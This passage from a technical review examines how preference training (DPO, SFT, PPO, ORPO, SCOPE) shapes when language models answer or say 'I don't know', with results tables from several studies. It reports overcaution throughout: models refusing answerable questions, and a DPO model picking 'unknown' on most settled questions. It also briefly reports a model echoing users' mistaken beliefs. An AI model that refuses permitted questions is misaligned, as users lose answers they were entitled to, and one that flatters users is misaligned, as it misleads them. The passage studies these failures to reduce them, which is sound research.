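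The two datasets differ in the share of questions the model can answer, which is 45% on TriviaQA and 25% on Natural Questions. Switching from SFT to DPO added about 24 right answers for every 100 known questions on TriviaQA and 20 on Natural Questions. It also removed about 14 warranted abstentions for every 100 unknown questions on TriviaQA and 11 on Natural Questions. The model's behaviour changed by similar amounts on both datasets, but Natural Questions has three unknown questions for every known one, so the lost abstentions outweigh the extra right answers there. If Natural Questions had TriviaQA's mix, these rates would put DPO about three points ahead of SFT, almost exactly its lead on TriviaQA. This is a rough calculation because some of the right answers were to questions labelled unknown.

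The reversal is therefore weak evidence that DPO generalises worse than SFT. It mostly shows that a model with a given willingness to answer will score well on one mix of questions and badly on another.

A third test used 8,857 questions about invented entities, so no model could have learned the answers. The model refused 98% of them after either SFT or DPO, and 91.67% even with the prompt alone. Recognising an unfamiliar entity seems to be much easier for a model than recognising that it has forgotten a fact about a familiar one.

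### Best of ten and PPO

Best-of-ten sampling leaves the language model as it was after the first round of SFT. The model writes ten responses to each question, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This gave the best truthful rate on TriviaQA, 78.96%, about one point above DPO, and also beat DPO on Natural Questions. The method requires generating and scoring ten responses for every question a user asks.

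Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, uses the same reward model to train the language model on fresh responses. It scored below DPO on both datasets. It had the most right answers on Natural Questions and the fewest warranted abstentions of the trained models, and it refused only 92.66% of the questions about invented entities, barely more than the prompt alone. The same preferences can therefore produce a more or less cautious model, depending on how the training uses them. On TriviaQA, the shares of right answers from DPO, best-of-ten and PPO are still closer to one another than any of them is to SFT's.

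### Pairs for a model with search results

For models that can also use retrieved passages, Sun and colleagues build different pairs for each of the four cases in their labelling scheme.

| Answer in memory | Answer in passages | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | "I don't know"; a wrong answer the model gave after reading the unhelpful passages |
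| No | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know"; a wrong answer despite the helpful passages; a wrong answer from memory alone |
| No | No | "I don't know" | A wrong answer from memory alone; a wrong answer after reading the unhelpful passages; the correct answer |

Including wrong answers in the pairs lets the model learn things it couldn't learn from refusals alone. For example, when the passages contain the answer and the model's memory doesn't, preferring the passages' answer to the model's wrong answer from memory trains the model to rely on the passages over its memory.

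The main ablations started from RAAT, a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to cope with misleading passages. RAAT never abstained on the test questions. Sun and colleagues trained it with a sum of three losses: DPO, SFT on the chosen responses, and a classification loss that trains the model to predict which of the four cases a question belongs to. Overall accuracy, which counts both correct answers to answerable questions and warranted abstentions, rose from 46.2% to 64.1%. The method reached 64.8% with Llama-2-13B and 65.5% with Llama-3-8B.

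They then removed one part at a time. In the table below, all figures are percentages, and "answerable" means that memory, the passages or both contain the answer. The share of answerable questions refused is derived from the published figures, and the other columns are as published.

| Part removed | Overall accuracy | Answerable: answered correctly | Answerable: refused | Abstention recall | Abstention precision |
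|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1 | 63.7 | 21 | 65.0 | 61.7 |
| DPO loss | 52.4 | 38.8 | 54 | 78.6 | 43.1 |
| SFT loss | 37.1 | 54.6 | 1 | 3.5 | 76.6 |
| Classification loss | 63.1 | 63.5 | 19 | 62.4 | 62.7 |
| Case: memory and passages | 57.0 | 54.6 | 27 | 61.5 | 53.9 |
| Case: memory only | 61.7 | 53.4 | 32 | 77.7 | 55.7 |
| Case: passages only | 58.6 | 58.5 | 23 | 58.7 | 56.5 |
| Case: neither | 48.2 | 73.3 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
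| Wrong answers, type WA1 | 61.8 | 68.8 | 10 | 48.4 | 71.2 |
| Wrong answers, type WA2 | 61.5 | 66.2 | 13 | 52.4 | 68.2 |
| Both types of wrong answer | 58.2 | 68.5 | 5 | 38.5 | 80.6 |

Without the DPO loss, the model refused more than half of the questions it should have answered. This is the largest rise in over-refusal in the table, and it matches what Cheng and colleagues saw with SFT. But DPO's advantage looks smaller in a separate comparison. A model trained only with SFT on the chosen responses had an overall accuracy of 52.2%, but adding three worked examples to its prompt, one of them a refusal, raised this to 59.7%. It then answered 63.1% of answerable questions correctly, almost as many as the full method. Much of SFT's over-refusal was evidently easy to reverse without preference pairs.

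Without the SFT loss, abstention nearly disappeared and overall accuracy fell to 37.1%, below that of the untouched RAAT model. (The paper's text gives this fall as 63.7% to 38.8%, but its table lists those figures for the run without DPO.) The classification loss made a difference of about one point, which could easily be chance because each row of the table reports a single training run scored on 3,000 questions.

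The next four rows show the effect of removing whole cases from the training data. Dropping questions with the answer in both places lowered the share of right answers by nine points and raised refusals of answerable questions from 21% to 27%. These questions give the simplest examples of an unnecessary refusal. They also seem to help the model learn to find answers in the passages, since without them its success on questions with the answer only in the passages fell from 52.8% to 43.9%.

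Questions the model can answer only from memory make up about 7% of the test data, yet leaving such questions out of training raised refusals of answerable questions to 32%. Without them, refusal is the correct response to every training question with unhelpful passages, so the model can learn to refuse whenever the passages don't help. Its accuracy on memory-only questions accordingly dropped from 68.9% to 47.9%.

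Leaving out the passages-only case, by contrast, barely changed refusals, but accuracy on questions that depended on the passages fell to 45.6%, mostly because the model gave more wrong answers. Memory-only accuracy rose slightly, to 72.1%.

When Sun and colleagues removed the questions that neither source could answer, they also removed every pair in which a refusal wins. The resulting model answered 73.3% of answerable questions correctly, the highest figure in the table, but it never abstained, even on unanswerable questions. RAAT, the model they started from, had never abstained either, and the remaining pairs didn't train it to.

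The last three rows show the effect of removing wrong answers from the rejected responses. Sun and colleagues separate wrong answers given from memory and wrong answers given with passages, and removing either type had much the same effect. The model abstained less often, and its abstentions were more often warranted. With both types removed, it refused only 5% of answerable questions, but it also failed to refuse in most of the cases where it should have. This is probably because the model would otherwise give these wrong answers, and training no longer directly discourages them once they are removed from the rejected responses. Removing them may also have changed the balance between pairs that favour refusing and pairs that favour answering, which would have a similar effect.

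Selective refusal also transferred imperfectly. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, a model trained on the original three datasets refused about 43% of the answerable questions, compared with about 14% for a model trained on HotpotQA itself. The first model erred towards refusing unfamiliar questions, unlike Cheng and colleagues' DPO model, which tended to answer them.

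### What the added SFT loss does

The DPO loss can fall even as the chosen response becomes less likely. An SFT loss on that response, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, falls only when the response becomes more likely. Sun and colleagues added this SFT loss because they saw DPO mostly making rejected responses less likely rather than improving the chosen ones.

This matters more for refusals than for most responses. RAAT had presumably given the refusal sentence a tiny probability, and making that probability ten times larger can satisfy the DPO objective without the model ever producing the sentence. Cheng and colleagues' model had already learned the sentence through SFT, so a small added SFT loss was enough. At their strictest threshold, a weight of 0.01 produced the gain of nearly 12 points in the truthful rate over DPO alone. Weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 gave slightly lower rates of 76.68%,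 75.55% and 75.72%, closer to the 74.75% of plain SFT. At a threshold of 0.5, where the model could already reproduce the sentence, every weight they tried lowered the truthful rate by about two points. The added loss seems to help when the model fails to produce the refusal, rather than in general.

A first round of SFT doesn't always prevent the fault. Song and colleagues also ran SFT before preference training, on models that answer questions about images. When the prompt didn't mention refusing, the 13-billion-parameter model gave these results:

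| Method | Right answers | Warranted abstentions | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.9% | 4.3% | 54.2% |
| SFT | 34.4% | 39.1% | 73.5% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 6.7% | 56.9% |
| CPO | 44.9% | 19.0% | 63.9% |
| ORPO | 45.8% | 20.4% | 66.2% |

DPO undid almost all the abstention that SFT had taught. This time, 60% of the questions were known, which should favour a model that answers readily, so the mix of questions can't explain why DPO did worse than SFT. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a preference term to an ordinary SFT loss, kept about three times as many warranted abstentions as DPO. CPO, which also includes an SFT term on the chosen responses, did nearly as well. Unlike DPO, neither method uses a reference model, so the SFT term may not account for the whole difference.

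The order changed again when the prompt allowed "I don't know" and gave two examples. ORPO reached a truthful rate of 76.6%, CPO 74.0% and DPO 71.1%, while SFT fell to 67.3%, below the untrained model's 69.4% with the same prompt. The methods therefore differ partly in how readily the model refuses unprompted, which a developer can adjust with a few lines of instructions.

The same weakness also appears in work on harmful requests. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) compares SFT with SFT followed by DPO in Hausa. After DPO, the models still refused every harmful prompt and wrongly refused only about 11% of harmless ones. But 94% to 95% of the refusals were of low quality, about as bad as before any training. After SFT alone, 32% to 45% were of high or medium quality. The paper concludes that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when to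 refuse. Preferring refusal over compliance doesn't reward the model for writing its refusals in good Hausa.

### When the rejected answer is true

In their oddest pair, Sun and colleagues mark the correct answer as the rejected response when neither the model's memory nor the passages support it, to avoid encouraging guessing.

A model that doesn't know when the Suez Canal opened can't tell whether 1869 or 1859 is correct. If training rewarded a lucky guess, it would reward guessing in general, and most guesses are wrong. An honest person who didn't know the date wouldn't state a guess as fact, even if it happened to be right.

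But Sun and colleagues could have avoided rewarding guesses without penalizing correct ones by leaving the correct answer out of these pairs, as Cheng and colleagues did. Rejecting the true date makes the model less likely to produce it. If the model has stored the date but can't quite recall it, the training might make it even harder to recall. No published ablation removes this pair alone, so the size of the harm or benefit is unknown. The closest evidence is the run without either type of wrong answer, in which the true answer was the only rejected response for questions that neither source could answer. That model still learned to abstain on 38.5% of the questions where it should have, with high precision, although the SFT loss on the refusal sentence must have contributed.

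Whether the pair is honest depends partly on the wording of the refusal. Sun and colleagues train the model to refuse by saying that the question is beyond its knowledge and that it doesn't know the answer. Under their strict labels, the pair can train the model to refuse this way even when it answers the question correctly nine times in ten. A hedged answer such as "I think it was 1869" would be more accurate and more useful, but the pairs contain none.

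The problem disappears if the refusal is about the supplied text instead. In *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, on 1,918 Australian legal questions. Each question appears twice. When the prompt contains the right legal text, the correct answer is preferred to "Given context is not sufficient to answer." When it contains a random text from an unrelated document, the preference is reversed. The refusal is then true even if the model remembers the case, because it is instructed to answer only from the supplied text. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses a similar rule. If the supplied text can't answer the question, an abstention is preferred to any attempted answer, even a correct one.

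Using each question twice also removes a possible shortcut. The same answer wins once and loses once, so neither the answer nor the question predicts which response is better. Only the match between question and text does. The results were strong:

| Text in the prompt | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right text | 53.2% | 1.5% |
| Wrong text | 87.3% | 99.3% |

Before training, the model refused too often because its prompt told it to refuse when the text was insufficient. Deleting that instruction largely stopped the mistaken refusals, but the model then no longer refused reliably when it had the wrong text. DPO fixed both problems, which prompting had failed to do. The test was fairly easy, since a random extract from another case is usually off topic. A search system is more likely to return a text about the right subject that lacks the needed detail.

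Researchers also disagree about how to score an unsupported true answer. Cheng and colleagues count it as truthful. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, put it in its own category, "unknown but answered correctly", and leave it out of their truthfulness measure. Sun and colleagues also give it no credit in their overall accuracy measure. A model that makes many lucky guesses would therefore score higher on Cheng and colleagues' measure than on the other two.

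### A counterexample from multiple choice

Pairing every refusal with an answer in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to refuse only when it should. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) trained SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, on questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes. Each question comes in two versions. In one, the context doesn't reveal which of two people the question is about, so the right choice is "unknown". In the other, extra detail identifies the person. Rath added 1,387 of these pairs to an ordinary SFT dataset, where they made up about 5% of the data.

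The trained model chose "unknown" on every ambiguous question, as intended. But Rath found that it also chose "unknown" on about 92% of the questions that the context answered, measured on those whose right answer goes against the stereotype. A DPO run that drew on the same pool of questions chose "unknown" on 99.8% of the ambiguous questions and about two-thirds of the questions that the context answered.

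The habit spread to subjects unrelated to stereotypes. Rath added the option "Cannot be determined", which is never correct, to questions from three benchmarks and counted how often each model picked it.

| Model | ARC-Challenge (science) | MMLU (academic subjects) | CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.1% | 13.0% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.0% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
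| DPO | 86.5% | 67.8% | 34.1% |

The DPO model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by 49 points when an abstention option was available. The model trained with SFT on matched examples showed a milder version of the same pattern on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions. It picked the abstention option 36.4% of the time, but without that option its accuracy was 75%, about the same as before training. It had kept its knowledge and learned to abstain when the option was available.

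The model may have refused so often partly because it could hardly tell the two versions apart. Before training, it chose the right person on only 55% of the settled questions. A model that can't distinguish the versions and copies the frequencies in its training data would give "unknown" half the probability and each person a quarter. Rath sampled answers at a temperature of 0.3, which exaggerates such differences and would raise that half to about 83%. The observed rates were higher still, so this can't be the full explanation, but it shows how perfectly balanced examples can produce a model that nearly always refuses.

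The format of the examples mattered too. In the runs that collapsed, the refusal was always the letter of an option printed in the question, which gave the model a simple cue. When Rath presented the same 5% of matched examples in a mix of letters, free text and shuffled options, the model chose "Cannot be determined" on only 4.9% of ARC-Challenge questions. On BBQ, it chose "unknown" for 27.7% of ambiguous questions, up from 15.0% with ordinary SFT, and its accuracy on unambiguous ones fell from 56.9% to 51.6%.

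## How the mix and source of pairs set the refusal rate

Training favours an answer over "I don't know" only when the model is likely enough to be correct. The ratio of pairs in which "I don't know" wins to pairs in which it loses sets that threshold.

### The threshold a mix implies

Suppose the only thing a model can sense about a question is its chance $p$ of answering correctly. Where that chance is 60%, its answer will be right on 60% of the training questions, and those pairs prefer the answer to "I don't know". The pairs for the other 40% prefer "I don't know". Suppose also that each pair of this second kind counts $k$ times, because the builder copied it or gave it extra weight. If $\Delta$ is the score of answering minus the score of abstaining, the loss on these questions is proportional to

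$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - k(1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when $p\,\sigma(-\Delta) = k(1-p)\,\sigma(\Delta)$. Since $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta) = e^{\Delta}$, the fitted odds of answering over abstaining are

$$e^{\Delta} = \frac{p}{k(1-p)}$$

Answering scores higher when these odds exceed 1, that is, when $p > k/(1+k)$. The threshold is 50% for $k = 1$, 75% for $k = 3$ and 90% for $k = 9$.

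The same threshold would be best for a quiz player who gains one point for a right answer, loses $k$ points for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. Choosing the mix therefore amounts to deciding how heavily to penalize a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues' score, right answers minus wrong ones, corresponds to $k = 1$.

DPO makes the change at the threshold much sharper. Its score is $\beta$ times the log of a probability ratio, so substituting it gives

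$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{answer})}{\pi_\theta(\text{abstain})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{abstain})}\left(\frac{p}{k(1-p)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10. If the reference model is equally likely to answer and to abstain, the trained model answers this often:

| Chance of being right | $k = 1$ | $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
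| 60% | 98% | 0.1% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 95% |

For $p = 0.6$ and $k = 1$, the fitted odds are 1.5, and raising them to the tenth power gives about 58. For $k = 3$, the fitted odds are 0.5, and the same power gives 1/1024. Tripling the weight of the refusal pairs therefore takes the model from nearly always answering these questions to almost never answering them.

A reference model that is 1,000 times as likely to answer as to abstain also lowers the threshold, from 50% to about 33% at $k = 1$ and from 75% to about 60% at $k = 3$.

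This assumes that the model estimates $p$ accurately. If its estimate were 60% for every question, it would abstain on all of them at $k = 3$, including those it would have answered correctly. The mix of pairs sets the threshold but doesn't help the model identify which questions have a $p$ above it.

The derivation also assumes that training minimizes the loss separately at each value of $p$. Real runs usually stop before reaching that minimum, and each update changes weights that the model uses for every question. Finally, the formula covers only two responses. DPO fixes only the ratio of their probabilities, so a hedged answer outside the pairs could take probability from both.

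Strict labels raise the threshold further, because $p$ is the chance that the label favours answering. A model that is right 90% of the time on a question passes Cheng and colleagues' ten-out-of-ten test only 35% of the time. For training to favour an answer, the model would need to be right about 93% of the time at $k = 1$ and about 97% at $k = 3$.

### Why equal numbers are not neutral

If a builder makes one pair per question and keeps every question, $k$ is 1 whatever the proportions turn out to be. It changes when the builder selects questions to reach a target mix. Let $u$ be the share of questions the model doesn't know in the original pool, and $s$ the share of refusal-chosen pairs in the finished dataset. Then

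$$k = \frac{s\,(1-u)}{u\,(1-s)}$$

An even split gives $k = 3$ and a threshold of 75% for a model that doesn't know the answers to a quarter of the questions, but $k = 1/3$ and a threshold of 25% for one that doesn't know three quarters of them. A 50:50 dataset therefore makes a model more cautious about answering the more it knows, which is probably the opposite of what the builder wants.

Sun and colleagues varied the share of training examples that prefer "I don't know", for models that can use retrieved passages. About 34% of their test questions for Llama-2-7B called for abstention. If the original training pool was similar, the formula gives these thresholds:

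| Share preferring "I don't know" | $k$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 34% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 66% |
| 70% | 4.6 | 82% |
| 90% | 18 | 95% |

These values are rough, because one question can produce several pairs and some of those pairs compare two answers.

As the share of pairs favoring abstention increased, the model answered fewer questions correctly, but a larger proportion of its attempts were right. This is consistent with the model needing more confidence before it answers. The F1 score for abstention, which combines precision and recall, improved as the share rose from 10% to 70%, but fell at very high shares because the model abstained too much. The best share was well above the natural 34%, which makes sense because the starting model never abstained and so needed more training to do it.

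But the experiment changed more than the threshold. The dataset was fixed at 5,000 examples, so each added refusal replaced an example that taught the model to use its memory or the passages. As the share of refusals rose, accuracy fell steadily on questions that only one of these sources could answer. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lost examples. The added SFT loss also trained the model on the refusal sentence more often. A cleaner test would keep every example and change only the weight of the refusal pairs.

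Long answers involve a similar choice, about what share of the claims to mark as uncertain.

### Mixing in ordinary pairs

Another way to limit refusals is to mix ordinary preference data with the refusal examples. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *MoHoBench* with models that answer questions about images. Their benchmark has 12,158 questions that can't be answered from the image, such as why a group of elephants has gathered by the water. The 28 models they tested refused only 21.3% of these questions on average.

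The training pairs combined honest responses from GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models, with dishonest responses from the models under test. The training data also included an equal number of examples from RLHF-V, a dataset of human corrections to models' descriptions of images, to prevent both too many refusals and too few. With DPO, the refusal rate rose from 13.1% to 96.9% for InternVL2.5-8B and from 14.3% to 89.5% for the 2-billion-parameter version.

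In a one-to-one mix of this kind, $k$ is close to infinite, not 1. RLHF-V pairs mostly compare a more accurate description with a less accurate one, so they don't show a good answer being preferred to a refusal. Where pairs do compare answering with refusing, the refusal is still preferred nearly every time. The RLHF-V pairs can preserve other abilities, but they limit refusals only indirectly.

The benchmark can't measure any resulting over-refusal because it has no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The main check on lost ability was MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, where the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 53.2 to 52.6. This suggests the model lost little knowledge, but MMMU questions are mostly multiple choice, which could hide a habit of refusing in free text.

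It is also unclear how much the models learned about what an image leaves out. GPT-4o rated the explanations in their refusals from 1 to 10, and the average hardly changed after DPO, from 5.1 to 4.9 for the larger InternVL model. About a third of the benchmark consists of subjective or philosophical questions, where a refusal has little to do with missing knowledge.

### Pairs balanced over four contexts

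The same problem arises when a model must decide whether to believe something in its prompt. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, using a method called SCOPE. The model always answers in these experiments, so distrust of the prompt takes the place of refusal.

The test has 1,000 questions, each in four versions. One question asks for the fuel cost of driving to a town 200 km away and back, which is $48. The clean version contains only the question. The misleading version adds that the official answer key gives 24, the cost of driving one way. The third version adds a correct key, and the fourth adds similar text that doesn't help. The main measure, the flip rate, is the share of the model's correct answers in the clean version that become wrong in the misleading version.

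The training data came from 5,000 other questions, built in these steps:

1. The model answered the misleading version. If it followed the hint to a wrong answer, that response became the rejected one, including its reasoning.
2. The same model's correct response to the clean version became the chosen one. If it had none, the researchers gave it a private note to help it reach the answer, and discarded responses that mentioned the note.
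3. The finished pair went into the dataset four times, once after each version of the prompt.

This gave 1,393 sets of four for Qwen3-4B and 2,360 for Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers then ran ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, sampling the four versions equally. A comparison run used the same loss and number of steps but only the misleading prompts. SFT used all four versions but no rejected responses. The table also includes results for a simple prompt warning that context may be unreliable, and for self-distillation, which trains a model on its own current responses with feedback. All figures in the table are percentages.

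| Model and method | Clean | Misleading | Correct hint | Irrelevant text | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| Warning in prompt | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 18.3 |
| SFT | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 17.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.2 | 80.3 | 95.9 | 91.2 | 20.1 |
| DPO, misleading only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
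| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
| Warning in prompt | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| SFT | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| Self-distillation | 63.0 | 51.7 | 73.7 | 63.7 | 34.1 |
| DPO, misleading only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 23.3 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 20.6 |

After DPO on misleading prompts alone, Llama scored 56.4% on questions with a correct hint, 14.5 points below its score of about 71% on clean questions. A model that ignored hints would have scored about the same on both, so Llama had apparently learned to reject whatever answer the hint supported.

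Always rejecting the hinted answer fits the one-sided data perfectly, because the hint supports the rejected response in every pair. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by making all hinted answers less likely, just as it can by making all refusals more likely when every pair favours refusing. In the correct-hint pairs, the hint supports the chosen response, so making hinted answers less likely raises the loss. The clean and irrelevant prompts support neither answer, so they don't counter this change, though they can help preserve ordinary accuracy.

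The evidence of distrust is much weaker for Qwen. After DPO on misleading prompts alone, its accuracy fell by 2.7 points with a correct hint and by 2.8 on clean questions, so a correct hint still raised accuracy by nearly four points, as it had before training. This looks like a small general loss of accuracy, so the case for blanket distrust depends mainly on one training run of Llama. Because the number of steps was fixed, that Llama run also repeated each misleading pair about four times as often as SCOPE did, which could have made the effect stronger.

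SCOPE made the models harder to mislead while preserving their existing ability to use correct hints. In testing, correct hints added 3.6 points to Qwen's score and 9.0 to Llama's before training, and 3.1 and 8.0 after. Sun, Chow and colleagues conclude that SCOPE teaches selective trust, but a model could satisfy all the pairs by ignoring every hint, because the chosen response is the same after all four prompts and usually comes from the clean version.

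SCOPE cut the flip rate by more than half for Qwen and by about a third for Llama. With false answer keys, the most damaging kind of hint for Qwen, the flip rate fell from 60.9% to 30.4%. Simpler methods achieved much of the overall gain, though. A warning in the prompt lowered Qwen's flip rate to 18.3%, only two points above SCOPE's. On Llama, SFT and SCOPE had almost the same flip rate, but SFT lost five points of accuracy with correct hints.

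The researchers then removed parts of the method, on Qwen only:

| Training pairs | Clean | Misleading | Correct hint | Irrelevant text | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four versions, matched | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
| Without correct hints | 93.1 | 79.7 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 15.7 |
| Without irrelevant text | 93.8 | 79.6 | 96.9 | 93.2 | 16.6 |
| Without clean questions | 93.4 | 79.1 | 97.1 | 93.1 | 17.0 |
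| Unmatched or random pairs | 92.4 | 72.7 | 97.7 | 92.8 | 23.6 |
| Misleading only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |

Matching, which means using the same two responses after all four prompts, had the largest effect on resistance to false hints. Without it, accuracy on misleading prompts fell by eight points. The topic and style of unmatched responses might reveal which kind of prompt they follow, and matching prevents this.

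Removing the correct-hint pairs lowered accuracy with correct hints slightly more than removing either of the other controls, and gave the lowest flip rate. Both changes are in the direction expected if those pairs restrain distrust, but they are small, and each row comes from a single training run. Repeating the ablations on Llama, where the distrust was severe, would be more informative.

On 300 questions from each of three outside benchmarks, SCOPE matched or beat the other methods in accuracy, though most of the differences were only a few points. One benchmark tests whether a model echoes a user's mistaken belief. Qwen did so 18.0% of the time both before and after SCOPE, so its greater resistance to false hints did not carry over to this kind of flattery.

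### A small model that refused despite two-sided pairs

The DPO model in Rath's multiple-choice study chose "unknown" far too often, although "unknown" was the preferred answer in its 2,774 training pairs only when the question was ambiguous. When the question had a clear answer, the preferred answer was the correct person.

If the model can't tell the two versions apart, then $p = 0.5$ and $k = 1$, and the threshold formula predicts that the odds will stay the same as in the reference model. Instead, the share of ambiguous questions on which the model chose "unknown" rose from 15.0% in the reference model to 99.8% after DPO.

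The rejected responses may explain the collapse. Rath describes the run as "DPO against the unknown letter", which suggests that "unknown" was the rejected answer on settled questions. If the rejected answer was often the other person instead, "unknown" was rarely rejected, the pairs were much less balanced than they look, and the formula would predict the collapse. If "unknown" was always the rejected answer on settled questions, the failure must come from something the formula leaves out, such as how single-letter answers generalise.

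The DPO model's refusals were indiscriminate. On settled questions whose right answer goes against the stereotype, it named a person 34.2% of the time, and 63% of those choices were right. The reference model named a person 95.2% of the time, and 60% of those choices were right. If the DPO model had refused the questions it found hardest, its accuracy on the rest should have risen much more.

The study also shows that the amount of abstention data can matter even when its balance stays the same. Rath added small sets of matched examples, each split equally between ambiguous and settled questions, to an SFT dataset of 51,760 ordinary examples.

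| Matched examples added | "Unknown" on ambiguous questions | Accuracy on settled questions | "Cannot be determined" on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 56.9% | 6.0% |
| 52 | 30.2% | 50.0% | 16.0% |
| 130 | 37.4% | 48.2% | 24.7% |
| 260 | 21.0% | 54.4% | 38.7% |

Using 52 examples, a thousandth of the data, doubled the rate of "unknown" answers on ambiguous questions. The drop at 260 examples may be chance, since two repeats with different random seeds gave 21.9% and 30.8%. On ARC-Challenge, the rate of "unknown" answers rose with every increase in the number of examples.

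These figures measure how often a model picks an abstention option offered in the question, which may not predict how often it would write "I don't know" unprompted. Very small models can also favour such options before any of this training, as a 360-million-parameter model from the same family did when it picked "Cannot be determined" on 93.4% of the ARC-Challenge questions. The 1.7-billion-parameter model rarely picked it before training, so its later behaviour reflects the training. However, Rath tried these interventions only on that model, mostly with a single run each.

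On CommonsenseQA, the abstention option had a letter that the model had never seen in training. Most versions of the model never or almost never chose it, but the DPO version often did. This suggests that the DPO version had learned to favour the option's meaning as well as its letter. The table's caption gives 0% for every version, which contradicts the table's row for DPO.

### Who writes the refusals

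Two datasets with the same mix of pairs can produce different refusal rates if different authors wrote the refusals. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Index SLM Technical Report*, 2026) compared two sources while training a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model at Bilibili, a Chinese video company. They looked at refusals of harmful requests, rather than refusals due to missing knowledge.

In both versions, the rejected response came from the model after SFT. In one, the chosen response was a refusal from a human-written collection. In the other, it was the same model's own refusal, which the researchers produced with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. They report that the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other things it had learned. The model's own refusals caused neither problem, so the researchers adopted those.

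They attribute this to the high perplexity of the human-written refusals. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model. If a model gives each token of a refusal a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1. If it gives each token 0.1, the perplexity is 10.

A response's perplexity affects how strongly DPO training changes the model. High perplexity doesn't raise the loss directly, because the loss compares each response only with its own starting probability. But when training raises the log-probability of a token with probability $q$, the gradient on that token's raw score is proportional to $1 - q$, so it is nine times as large for a token at 0.1 as for one at 0.9. Larger gradients through shared weights are more likely to disturb unrelated behaviour, including answers to harmless questions.

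The published example suggests another possible cause. In response to a request to create a computer virus, the human writer apologises, declines to answer "for now" and invites another question. This refusal doesn't mention viruses, so it would fit any request. The model's own response is that it can't provide steps for creating computer viruses. A model that learns the human-written refusal can easily use it elsewhere, which is harder with the other refusal because it is specific to the request. The comparison changed both the author and the content of the refusals, so it can't show which one mattered.

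Using one model for both responses also removes differences in style. Huang and Goyal found that models learn such differences from their training pairs. In the human-written version, every refusal differed in style, in a consistent way, from the response it was preferred over. The *MoHoBench* training data has a similar difference, since stronger models wrote the honest responses and the models under test wrote the dishonest ones.

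Li, Zhang and colleagues give no refusal rates for either version, so the size of the effect is unknown. Their general evaluation compares only the final model with the one before DPO. After DPO, the average score rose slightly, from 2.295 to 2.318 out of 3, but the knowledge score fell from 2.218 to 2.123. DPO also covered writing and instruction following, so the fall may be unrelated to refusals.

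The result could plausibly extend to "I don't know", because Son and colleagues found that the two kinds of refusal overlap inside models. Builders can generate these abstentions in the same way, by instructing the model to admit when it lacks an answer and then removing the instruction from the training prompt. A useful experiment would compare training on these abstentions with training on equally specific human-written ones, using the same questions and proportions, and count how often each model refuses questions it could have answered.

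## Hedged answers paired with confident ones

Refusal pairs contain no hedged answers, so dataset builders have to pair hedged answers with confident ones to make a model's hedges informative. Many datasets instead rank right answers over wrong ones and ignore confidence, but training on them can still change how confident the model is.

### Right answers over wrong ones

A pair of this kind, such as one that prefers 1869 to 1859 as the year the Suez Canal opened, doesn't directly reward a hedged or a confident tone, but it may still have side effects.

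Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) tested whether such pairs make a model less likely to admit its mistakes in *Forward versus Backward*. They sampled up to five solutions to each of 2,000 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, seeking one right and one wrong, and used DPO to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer the right one. They trained another copy to check answers, using pairs in which the correct verdict on a proposed answer (PASS or FAIL) was preferred to the incorrect one. Each model then solved new problems and judged its own answers.

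| Training pairs | Problems solved | Errors flagged | Right answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| Right solution over wrong | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% |
| Right verdict over wrong | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% |

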